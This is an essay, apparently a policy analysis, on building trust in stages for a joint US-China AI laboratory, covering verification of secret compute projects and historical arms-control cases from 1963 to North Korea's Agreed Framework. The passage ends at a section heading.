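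Other accounts make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A difference in scores does not translate directly into months, though, and on tests that the best models nearly master, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, reports that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Businessweek also asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Kimi K3's site cost $11.91, against $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5, but most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test gives little evidence of which model is most capable.

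The trend is also disputed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to as much as nine months. A designer could reasonably plan for a gap of four to nine months and should expect to revise that estimate before every stage.

In the invented example, suppose that what A could learn from B is worth only 5 to A outside the project. A would then stay at the third stage without depositing anything, because 5 is less than the 25 it gains from future cooperation. B would have to deposit more than 35. Under a schedule that equalised the risks, the laggard (B) would therefore put up a larger seizable stake, and the leader (A) would then contribute more of its secrets once that stake was in place.

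This calculation leaves out other risks to the laggard. If both countries held identical weights, the one with 16 times the computing power could run about 16 times as many copies, so the leader might be tempted to pool ideas for a while and then go on alone. China might also lose some of the researchers it sent to a joint laboratory. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. China could reasonably insist on the equal split of inference compute that Goldstein and Salib propose before it sends its best researchers or cuts back its own programme.

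### Sharing openly from the start

Goldstein and Salib are much more relaxed about secrets. They compare their joint laboratory with Silicon Valley, where researchers from competing companies exchange ideas at parties. Companies regard such leaks as a loss, but Goldstein and Salib argue that leaks help rival states that need to progress together, because each shared idea increases what both can build.

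Another argument for this view is that sharing ends duplicated research. Much already leaks through distillation, blog posts and researchers' conversations, so a leader that guards its secrets may be protecting less than it thinks. Sharing everything at once would also close the gap quickly, shortening the period in which a state that is falling behind might consider a preventive attack.

Open sharing removes a partner's reason to stay. Suppose A's secrets are worth 40 to B. If A releases them in ten parts worth 4 each, B could leave with 4 after the first part but would give up the other 36. If A releases them all on the first day, B could leave with all 40. Lockwood and Thomas found the same for irreversible contributions in general. Sharing ideas does let both partners build more, but a partner that leaves takes the larger stock of ideas with it.

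Some in the leading country would object to narrowing the gap at all. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese developers, argues that distillation and evasion of export controls have kept China close. It thinks that if the United States and its allies stopped both, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A government that believed this would see open sharing as giving away an advantage it could otherwise keep. China would have more to fear from a lead that long than from the present one.

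The risk of sharing secrets with a partner depends largely on how quickly those secrets lose their value. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If a partner stole the weights of a model already on the market, one about as good would therefore probably be free to download a few months later. The theft would give the partner a short head start, H, and the gains from staying in the joint project could outweigh it if the project kept producing better models.

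That suggests a compromise in which the partners keep their newest joint model under split control and hand over full copies only when something comparable is publicly available. From the first stage, they could freely share techniques that other companies have already discovered. Each partner would then always have a newer model to look forward to, and a partner that left could take little that it couldn't soon get elsewhere. The delay would have to be longer if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because a lead of a few months could then grow much larger.

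## What each stage must test, and what to do when a test fails

Partners who raise the stakes only after a good stage need to know what a good stage looks like. The absence of trouble is a poor guide, because a stage can also go smoothly with an unreliable partner who has found nothing worth stealing yet or has cheated without anyone noticing.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of reliability only if an unreliable partner might have failed. Suppose a government thinks its partner is 60 per cent likely to be reliable, and the next stage would expose an unreliable partner 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such partners, the 60 reliable ones would pass, and so would 28 of the 40 unreliable ones. Of the 88 that pass, 60 are reliable, so a pass should raise the government's estimate to 60/88, or about 68 per cent.

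In general, if p is the belief before the stage and d is the chance that the stage exposes an unreliable partner, the belief after a pass is

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

| Chance that a stage exposes an unreliable partner | Belief after one pass, starting from 60% | Passes needed to go above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | No number is enough |
| 30% | 68% | 8 |
| 70% | 83% | 3 |
| 95% | 97% | 1 |

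Suppose that in the next stage the government would gain 10 with a reliable partner and lose 30 with an unreliable one. It should proceed only if its belief that the partner is reliable is above 75 per cent, so it should go on at 83 per cent but not at 68. A stage that every cheat would pass leaves that belief at 60 per cent, however friendly the year has been.

The chance that a stage exposes an unreliable partner is the chance that the partner cheats at that stage multiplied by the chance that the cheating is caught. If 40 per cent of unreliable partners would cheat now and inspectors would catch three quarters of those, the stage exposes 30 per cent. Even perfect inspection would expose only 40 per cent. If the stakes are about to rise faster than the pace limit allows, hardly any unreliable partners will cheat yet, so inspectors will learn almost nothing about which partners are unreliable.

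Partners can estimate the inspectors' part of this figure by planting violations. Each side could, with the other's agreement, hide some chips and see whether inspectors find them. They would need a fairly large number of trials, because if inspectors found 6 of 20 planted caches, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. Even if every traitor would cheat at this stage, a pass could then justify a belief anywhere from 63 to 77 per cent.

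The last column of the table is also optimistic, because it assumes that every stage gives a new, independent chance of catching a cheat. If inspectors can never find a certain kind of hiding place, a partner that used it in the first stage will still go undetected in the eighth. In the extreme case, where the method always finds 30 per cent of cheats and never finds the rest, the belief stays at 68 per cent however many stages the partner passes.

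Much of the value of good inspection is that it also deters cheating. But a partner that behaves well because inspectors are watching has not shown what it would do unwatched. Five years without a detected violation therefore support continuing on the same terms, but only weakly support ending inspections.

### Good conduct inside the laboratory

In a joint AI laboratory, it is easiest to observe whether each government pays on time, sends capable researchers and leaves the model weights alone. These observations are weak evidence of whether a government is running a secret parallel project. A government running one has a strong reason to behave well in the laboratory, because it gets techniques there. North Korea, for example, enriched uranium in secret while inspectors watched its frozen reactor.

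*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates two questions that a verifier has to answer. The first is whether the activities a state has declared are what it says they are and comply with the rules. The second is whether the state has declared everything. A rational cheat will break the rules where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

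Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of partners who cheat inside the laboratory but only 10 per cent of those who run a secret project elsewhere. If an unreliable partner would cheat elsewhere, a year in which inspectors find nothing should raise a government's belief that its partner is reliable from 60 per cent to only 62.5 per cent. A government that treated the laboratory's clean record as evidence about cheating anywhere would raise that belief to 97 per cent.

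The weak part is also the hardest to strengthen. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. They do not think states can yet verify rules about what each does in its own data centres, though they expect a few years of serious effort to change that. A joint laboratory pools resources, but a promise not to compete with it is a rule about what each state does in its own data centres.

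Finding a secret project would also be ambiguous evidence, because a reliable government that feared betrayal might keep one as insurance. The partners could reduce this ambiguity by letting each keep a declared national project of limited size. Then only a government that wanted a larger one would have a reason to hide anything.

### What could reveal a secret parallel project

A secret project needs chips, electricity, a building and staff, and each leaves traces. It can occupy a site nobody knows about or run in a known data centre under a false description.

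| Method | What it can reveal | Main blind spot | When partners could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips going to undeclared sites | Chips sold before tracking began | Soon, with the chipmakers' help |
| Satellite images and power use | Large sites | Small sites, and who is using a large one | Now |
| Inspections | What is in a declared or suspected building | Buildings that nobody suspects | Now, with the host's consent |
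| Power sensors and network taps | Undeclared work on declared chips | Undeclared chips and small diversions | After several years of development |
| Security features in the chips | What each chip has computed | Chips whose owner has broken the security | Later, perhaps only after replacing many chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Soonest |
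| National intelligence | Potentially anything, without consent | Unpredictable, and hard to prove to others | Now |

Chips are the best starting point because very few companies can make advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that halting production as a last resort is feasible because so few factories exist. No covert factory could make such chips today, so if tracking worked, partners would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

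That first search is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and Epoch had identified the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of all the chips, though it was looking only for large buildings.

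Two governments working together could do better. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about a proposed US–China agreement, reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and searches for large sites. That would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips unaccounted for.

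According to Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts in satellite images, mainly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts powers roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which 10,000 H100s running at half their top speed could do in about five days. The best models of late 2026 need far more computation, but a government that could bring techniques home from a joint laboratory would need less than one starting alone.

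Power use is a weak clue for similar reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, any of which could house part of a project spread over several sites. Computing per unit of power also rises about 1.6-fold a year, so computing that takes 10 megawatts today would take about 1 megawatt in five years at that rate. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so their proposals cover small data centres too.

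A project can also be hidden at a site in plain view. Epoch AI built its open database, *AI data centers*, from satellite images and permits. But Epoch has acknowledged, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret deals.

Sensors inside the building could help with this. Baker and colleagues describe meters that record how much power the chips draw, so a verifier can compare it with what the declared work should need. If a company says its chips are training a small model and they draw high power for twice as long as that would take, they are probably doing something else too. A small diversion would fall within the margin of error of such estimates. Taps on the cables between chips would show more, but the most thorough version would require chipmakers to redesign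 the hardware around the chips.

Security features built into the chips could record exactly what each chip did, but whoever houses the chips may be able to defeat these features, as with secure enclaves. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware, and that flaws in a chip's physical design usually cannot be repaired. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

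People are harder to control than machines. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret site would also involve builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that each government regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls, where everyone stays equally long, so the government cannot tell who has talked. The verifier would see only narrow answers to questions agreed in advance.

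These programmes are cheap, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A government could pick a few dozen loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. AI that does more of the engineering would make that easier by reducing the number of people a project needs. Intelligence agencies would therefore remain important. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself.

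The methods work best in combination, because evading one can expose a cheater to another. A government might build underwater to avoid satellites, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees could reveal the project.

### Phasing in verification

Partners can also build up verification in stages, and they should strengthen it before each increase in the stakes. If a contribution is safe only when inspectors can detect a secret project, partners should hold it back until inspectors have found planted test projects at an acceptable rate. Partners are usually tempted to open the joint laboratory first, as a gesture of goodwill, and leave the harder inspections to later talks.

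Chip tracking should come first, even before the laboratory opens, because every untracked chip adds to what a partner could hide. Once new chips are tracked, the hidden stock matters less as it ages. If the monitored stock doubled in computing power every year, a cache equal to 1.5 per cent of it today would equal about 0.2 per cent after three years. A cheat could still do harm with that much, but would find it harder to keep up.

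Interviews and whistleblower offices need no new technology, so they can start at about the same time. Inspectors can then watch the declared data centres in person while engineers develop sensors to do part of that work. In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors similarly start with continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant features in the chips later allow fewer inspections. Baker and colleagues recommend running a pilot programme for the sensors, then having expert hackers attack them, and only then manufacturing them.

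Inspection itself raises the stakes, because it can expose military and commercial secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make compliance credible without exposing those secrets. One scheme from Harack and colleagues needs monitoring devices in each country's data centres and a jointly checked data centre to analyse the results privately. Building that centre would be a useful early joint project, because the partners could do it without sharing any model and would learn whether they can agree on what counts as secure.

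### When an honest partner fails a test

Tests can also fail honest partners. Sensors break, staff misfile inventories, and an informant may be mistaken or malicious. If each test wrongly fails an honest partner 5 per cent of the time, about 23 per cent of honest partners would appear to break the agreement at least once in five stages.

How much a failed test should lower a government's confidence in its partner depends on how confident it was before. If a reliable partner fails a stage 5 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 30 per cent, one failure should cut a 60 per cent belief that the partner is reliable to 20 per cent, but a 95 per cent belief only to 76 per cent. A government that reacts the same way in both cases is ignoring its partner's record.

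The table compares three rules over five stages, using these failure rates. Under the third rule, an investigation clears 90 per cent of honest partners and confirms the guilt of 80 per cent of unreliable ones. These percentages and the failure rates are invented.

| Response to a failure | Honest partners wrongly expelled | Unreliable partners that reach full scale | Typical time to full scale |
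|---|---|---|---|
| End the project | 23% | 17% | 5 stages |
| Step back one stage | None | All, eventually | 5.5 stages if honest, 10.7 if not |
| Pause and investigate | 2.5% | 25% | 5 stages, plus any pauses |

Ending the project at the first failure excludes the most traitors, and a partner that knows the rule will be careful. But it also ends nearly a quarter of the sound partnerships. If the alternative is an arms race, that is a serious loss, and officials who know this will be reluctant to report a failure.

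Stepping back one stage makes an honest partner take about 10 per cent longer. An unreliable partner takes about twice as long but still reaches full scale. The rule also works only for contributions that the partners can withdraw, so it cannot undo a transfer of algorithms.

Pausing to investigate works best here because the partners gather new information before deciding. If they overlooked one failure and ended the project at the second, without investigating, they would expel about 2 per cent of honest partners, much as with an investigation, but would let through 53 per cent of unreliable ones.

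Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for an explanation. They note that standing commissions of experts have helped settle such questions in arms control. The verifier can then investigate the suspect site more closely, ask for more intrusive access, or demand that the partner switch off some or all of its AI chips. Each step is more burdensome than the last, so honest partners have a reason to keep good records and resolve questions early.

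If one partner is suspected of running a secret parallel project, pausing the joint laboratory would not stop work at the hidden site, so a cheat would gain ground for as long as the inquiry lasted. The partners should therefore set a deadline for the inquiry in advance and agree that refusing access counts as a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors similarly presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. The partners could also keep the laboratory's ordinary work going during an inquiry while freezing new transfers of secrets.

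### When forgiveness helps and when it invites cheating

Game theorists have studied mistakes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they usually call noise. They start with tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It works well when nobody makes mistakes, but one accidental defection can set off a long feud. If A pulls her tokens by mistake, B pulls in the next round while A pushes, and then A pulls to punish B. Each player alternates between 4x and nothing, averaging 2x instead of 3x, until another accident changes the pattern.

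Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared remedies for noise using computer tournaments, simulated evolution and mathematical analysis. A generous player lets some defections go unpunished. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistake without hitting back, so the retaliation ends after one round. Generosity did very well when the other players had not adapted to noise, but contrition restored cooperation even faster when they had adapted.

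These results need care where inspectors are involved. In Wu and Axelrod's work, noise means errors in carrying out a choice, and a player who makes such an error knows it. A government whose staff lost track of 200 chips is in that position. It can admit the lapse, pay the agreed penalty and accept extra inspections without retaliating. A government accused because of a false alarm has nothing to be contrite about and would probably resent accepting a penalty. Generosity or an investigation suits false alarms better.

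Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the strategies that perform best under noise generally forgive as much as possible, which also makes them easier to exploit. In the same study, raising the rewards for cooperation made it easier to keep exploiters out.

The token payoffs show how much forgiveness is safe. Suppose a player notices each defection with probability d and answers it by withholding cooperation for one round, except for a share g that she forgives. A defector gains x now, and a round of punishment costs him 3x one period later. If we ignore false alarms, cheating does not pay as long as 3δd(1 − g) is at least 1, where δ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9:

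- If she notices every defection, she can forgive up to 63 per cent of them.
- If she notices 70 per cent, she can forgive up to 47 per cent.
- If she notices 30 per cent, she cannot deter cheating even by forgiving none, and has to impose penalties heavier than one lost round.

Partners can therefore forgive some violations when they are likely to detect them, but forgiveness is dangerous when detection is poor. This is a problem for a joint AI project, because the partners would observe conduct inside the laboratory well but secret projects badly. They could excuse a good deal in the laboratory, but the penalty for a confirmed secret project would have to be far larger than its owner's potential gain. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. A violation worth 4 that inspectors catch 30 per cent of the time needs a penalty above about 13.3.

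Small, repeated violations need separate treatment, since partners soon treat a known tolerance as an allowance. Suppose the partners agree to overlook discrepancies of up to 2 per cent in each annual count of 100,000 chips. A partner could divert 2,000 chips a year without breaking any rule, and after five years it would have 10,000, enough for a site that satellite analysts might miss. Baker and colleagues suggest answering ambiguous violations with partial penalties, so that a series of them cannot add up to a large violation that goes unpunished. The partners should also keep a running total of discrepancies across stages, and investigate if the total looks suspicious, even when no single year's discrepancy does.

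### Signs that a stage is testing nothing

A designer can review a proposed stage by looking for these signs before it begins:

- An unreliable partner would gain little by cheating during the stage, or expects a much larger prize soon after it.
- Nobody can describe a result that would stop the next stage from going ahead.
- The treaty fixes the date of the next stage, whatever the inspectors find.
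- The tests cover only the joint site and the declared chips.
- The partner under test decides which buildings inspectors visit, and when.
- Inspectors have never found a planted violation with the method, or have never tried.
- The test repeats an earlier one that the partner has had time to learn to evade.
- Staff who would know about a secret project have no safe way to report it.
- The partners have excused every earlier failure as a mistake without investigating any of them.

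## What past phased build-ups between rivals show

Rival governments have also built up cooperation in phases, with far more at stake than in any laboratory game. The four cases here began with a speech, a working group, a nuclear freeze and a docking in orbit. Three led to arrangements that lasted for decades, and one ended with a partner building nuclear weapons.

### Washington and Moscow in 1963

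In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for winding down the Cold War step by step, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). One side publicly announces a conciliatory act, carries it out without waiting for a deal, and invites the other side to respond in kind. If the other side does, the next act is bigger. Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) explains that each act had to be small and reversible enough to keep the initiator safe, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something had changed.

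Osgood thought the superpowers already copied each other's hostile moves, so they might copy friendly ones too. In *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), The Harvard Crimson reported his observation that newspapers in both countries had changed their tone after Moscow released airmen from a downed American plane and Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights had stopped.

An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists the rules of GRIT. The initiator should make gestures in different fields, take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates, and persist for a long time even if it gets no response. Schelling's instalments, by contrast, stop as soon as one side fails to do its part. Persisting suits rivals who need several gestures before they believe any of them. But Kydd's reassurance model implies that low-risk gestures prove little, however many there are.

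The two superpowers had already tried restraint once. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958. After a last burst of testing that autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped, and talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the negotiators came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May and the political climate worsened. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

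The second attempt began on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In his *American University Commencement Address*, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The pledge was a small first step, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and Kennedy could have withdrawn it at any time.

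According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech, and within ten days the two sides agreed on a hotline, a direct emergency link between Moscow and Washington. The test ban talks opened on 15 July. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bunn adds that both superpowers reduced their output of nuclear explosives, their defence budgets and their troops in Central Europe.

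#### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Each side could check from a distance whether the other was testing in the atmosphere, because fallout drifts across borders. Underground tests were harder to identify. According to a government history in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), American officials could not tell many of them from earthquakes by seismic signals alone, so they wanted inspections on Soviet soil. Soviet officials said national means of detection were enough.

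The two sides haggled for years over the number of inspections. American negotiators began by asking for 20 a year, a fifth of the unidentified events in Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to accept six or even five. The Soviet Union usually offered three, but it withdrew the offer in late 1961 and went back to offering two or three at the end of 1962.

The remaining gap between the offers made little difference to the chance of catching a secret test. If there were 100 unidentified events a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 inspections would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one test. Five inspections would have a 23 per cent chance, and three would have a 14 per cent chance. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites, so the real chances were better, but neither final offer would have caught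 a careful cheat reliably.

Khrushchev also had a reason other than cheating to refuse inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A government that refuses inspection may therefore be hiding weakness, and its rival may mistake the refusal for evidence of a violation.

In the end the negotiators banned only the tests that each side could detect for itself. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty did a great deal for public health but made underground testing routine, which helped both superpowers keep developing weapons. The Nuclear Museum cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who argues that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries because underground tests cost much more.

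#### Did the gestures cause the thaw?

The best-known analysis is the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's article *The Kennedy Experiment*. He treated the summer of 1963 as a test of the theory behind GRIT and thought that it had largely worked. He argued that the exchange stalled that autumn because it was succeeding too well. The Soviet Union began to offer initiatives of its own, so Washington had to reciprocate or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected with growing bitterness, and the administration did not want more accommodations just before an election year.

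There are good reasons to doubt that the speech caused as much as this implies. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Clinton St. Quarterly's writer that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech, and that Bundy had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards. Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Kennedy could have followed the method without knowing the book, so the timing matters more than this disagreement. The speech mentioned the hotline as an existing proposal and announced talks that Khrushchev had already accepted. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been in secret contact before it.

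The two governments also had other motives. Kennedy wanted a test ban to pressure China, which was about to become a nuclear power, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China too. *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) traces the thaw to the nuclear stalemate and to demands for reform that leaders on both sides shared. The gestures probably helped two governments that already wanted an agreement to reach one quickly. The case is much weaker evidence that gestures can make governments want one.

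#### Living with small violations

The treaty survived although both sides arguably broke it. It forbade underground tests that sent radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, but some tests leaked. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the negotiators had not settled what counted as debris. Washington included gases, while Moscow counted only particles.

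American aircraft collected debris from a Soviet nuclear test in January 1965. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter privately with the Soviet ambassador and said it might have been an accident. The ambassador denied that any debris had left Soviet territory. In December 1970 an American test in Nevada sent a cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and monitors found particles from it in Canada. American officials then stopped underground tests for six months and worked on containing them better. Soviet officials spent little on the problem, and an American diplomat counted six Soviet leaks in the year to December 1971. By then both governments were following what he called a gentlemen's agreement not to publicise the incidents.

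This tolerance kept the treaty in force, and the violations were too small to threaten either side's security. But it also kept people downwind from learning about the leaks. Partners who privately agree to forgive small breaches can end up preserving an agreement while failing the people it was meant to protect.

The nuclear powers did not sign a treaty against all tests until 1996, and the US Senate has not approved it. The first exchange of 1963 led to a limited agreement within eight weeks, but the partners never completed the next stage, a full ban.

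### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since independence, and from the 1950s in nuclear technology too. By the early 1980s both were working on uranium enrichment in plants that no international inspector visited. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs.

Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, dates the change in relations to around 1980. Carasales was an Argentine ambassador, so he saw much of this history from Argentina's side. The two countries settled a dispute over the waters of the Paraná River in 1979. In May 1980 their military presidents signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy, but it stalled while both governments dealt with economic trouble and the coming return to civilian rule.

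Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's elected president in December 1983, and José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades in March 1985. In May 1985, Argentina's foreign ministry proposed a large first step, according to documents collected in the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*. The two countries would inspect each other and jointly renounce "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which use the same devices as bombs.

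Argentina and Brazil still had little trust in each other. That summer Brazilian newspapers reported that the army minister favoured developing a bomb. In October a Brazilian air force plane twice flew over Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. When Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu in November, Brazil declined mutual inspection and suggested a joint working group instead. Their declaration committed both countries to peaceful nuclear programmes and put the group under the two foreign ministries. Carasales thinks that putting the diplomats in charge helped the group succeed, because they were keener on cooperation than anyone else in either government.

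#### Opening the plants

In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that had apparently been dug for a nuclear test. Alfonsín responded by inviting Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu, the plant that worried Brazil most. Sarney went in July 1987. Before announcing in September that Brazil too could enrich uranium, he sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian enrichment plant at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney saw Argentina's reprocessing laboratory at Ezeiza that November. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other material for bombs, from used reactor fuel.

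The visits raised the stakes by exposing each government's most sensitive known site to the other's president and his technical advisers, though neither government gave away the technology inside. They tested whether each leader could make his own nuclear establishment admit the other side, but they could not rule out secret sites elsewhere. Carasales stresses that until 1989 none of the agreements used the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding", so the partners built confidence for four years without any system for checking each other's materials.

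Meanwhile the two countries were tying their economies together. They signed an integration act in 1986, with additional protocols on nearly 30 subjects, and a broad treaty in 1988. Breaking the nuclear understanding would have put these ties at risk, so each president also had an economic reason to keep it.

Formal inspection was the last step. Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín in 1989 and Fernando Collor succeeded Sarney in 1990. Both came from opposition parties, and many observers asked whether the process would continue, but the new presidents sped it up. Collor sealed one of the Cachimbo shafts in September 1990 and renounced peaceful nuclear explosions at the United Nations. In November he and Menem agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear materials. On 18 July 1991 the two countries signed a treaty in Guadalajara that set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting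 and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's experts inspect the other's plants. In December the two governments and ABACC signed an agreement that let the IAEA inspect as well. ABACC was still working when the two countries celebrated its thirtieth anniversary (MercoPress, *Argentina and Brazil commemorate when they agreed to make Latin America*, 2021).

#### The steps or the end of military rule?

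Democracy does not explain the whole change. The visits began only after the generals had gone, but military governments had already settled the river dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. The Wilson Center's documents show that Brazil's military government also proposed a joint renunciation of peaceful nuclear explosions in 1984, and that the change of government in Brasília interrupted the talks.

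Civilian rule still seems to have mattered a great deal, and it probably explains why the process sped up in 1985. The 1980 agreement had produced little until then, and an elected president had his own reasons to want foreign scrutiny of programmes that his armed forces controlled. In Brazil the military's programme ran in parallel with the official one, and a nuclear chief whom Collor appointed helped to dismantle it. The steps also help to explain why the process survived a change of government in both countries. The working group became a permanent committee that met every 120 days, and by the time both presidents left office, officials from the two sides dealt regularly with each other.

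A more basic doubt is whether either country was an unreliable partner to begin with. Researchers who brought former officials together concluded in the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) that the countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015) finds that some Brazilian officers wanted a weapons programme but never dominated. The navy, which won control of nuclear policy, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against the bomb. Carasales does describe a nuclear rivalry, but one driven more by a wish to keep up than by fear of attack.

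If they are right, the visits reassured two reliable partners who had misjudged each other. That is an achievement, because such partners can easily arm against each other by mistake. But it leaves open whether visits would have exposed a government that was building a bomb.

### The United States and North Korea

North Korea was a far harder partner, and the build-up of cooperation with it began on the brink of war. In 1993 it refused IAEA inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, where inspections might have shown how much plutonium it had already made, and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The roughly 8,000 rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs.

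President Clinton's officials considered a preventive attack on Yongbyon. The Pentagon was confident that it could destroy the plants but expected North Korea to respond by starting a war that would kill or wound hundreds of thousands of people. The administration was instead preparing sanctions and sending reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and got Kim Il Sung to offer a freeze. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

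#### A schedule of exchanges

The Framework is the most explicit phased build-up of the four. It tied what each side gave to what the other had already done.

| Stage | North Korea's part | The American side's part |
|---|---|---|
| Within months | Freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, and let the IAEA watch them | Begin deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
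| Once much of the first new reactor was complete | Account fully to the IAEA for past plutonium, before key nuclear parts arrived | Deliver the key parts |
| As the two new reactors were completed | Send the used fuel abroad and dismantle the old plants | Finish both reactors, with a target date of 2003 |

An international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to supply the new reactors, which would be less suited to making weapons material than the one at Yongbyon.

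The opening stage was a good test of one thing, whether North Korea would keep the frozen plants shut. Inspectors living near the site, with cameras and seals, could tell at any time whether the plants were running, and the plants stayed shut for eight years. The freeze also had a lasting effect that neither side had to enforce, because the two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed on their building sites and North Korea never finished them.

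But the schedule let North Korea keep its strongest assets. The fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon in sealed canisters, and the reactor and reprocessing plant stayed intact. If the agreement broke down, North Korea could restart both within months, while the United States could not recover oil that North Korea had already burned. North Korea was to give up these assets only at the end, after it received the new reactors, which the American side was slowest to deliver.

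#### Delay and collapse

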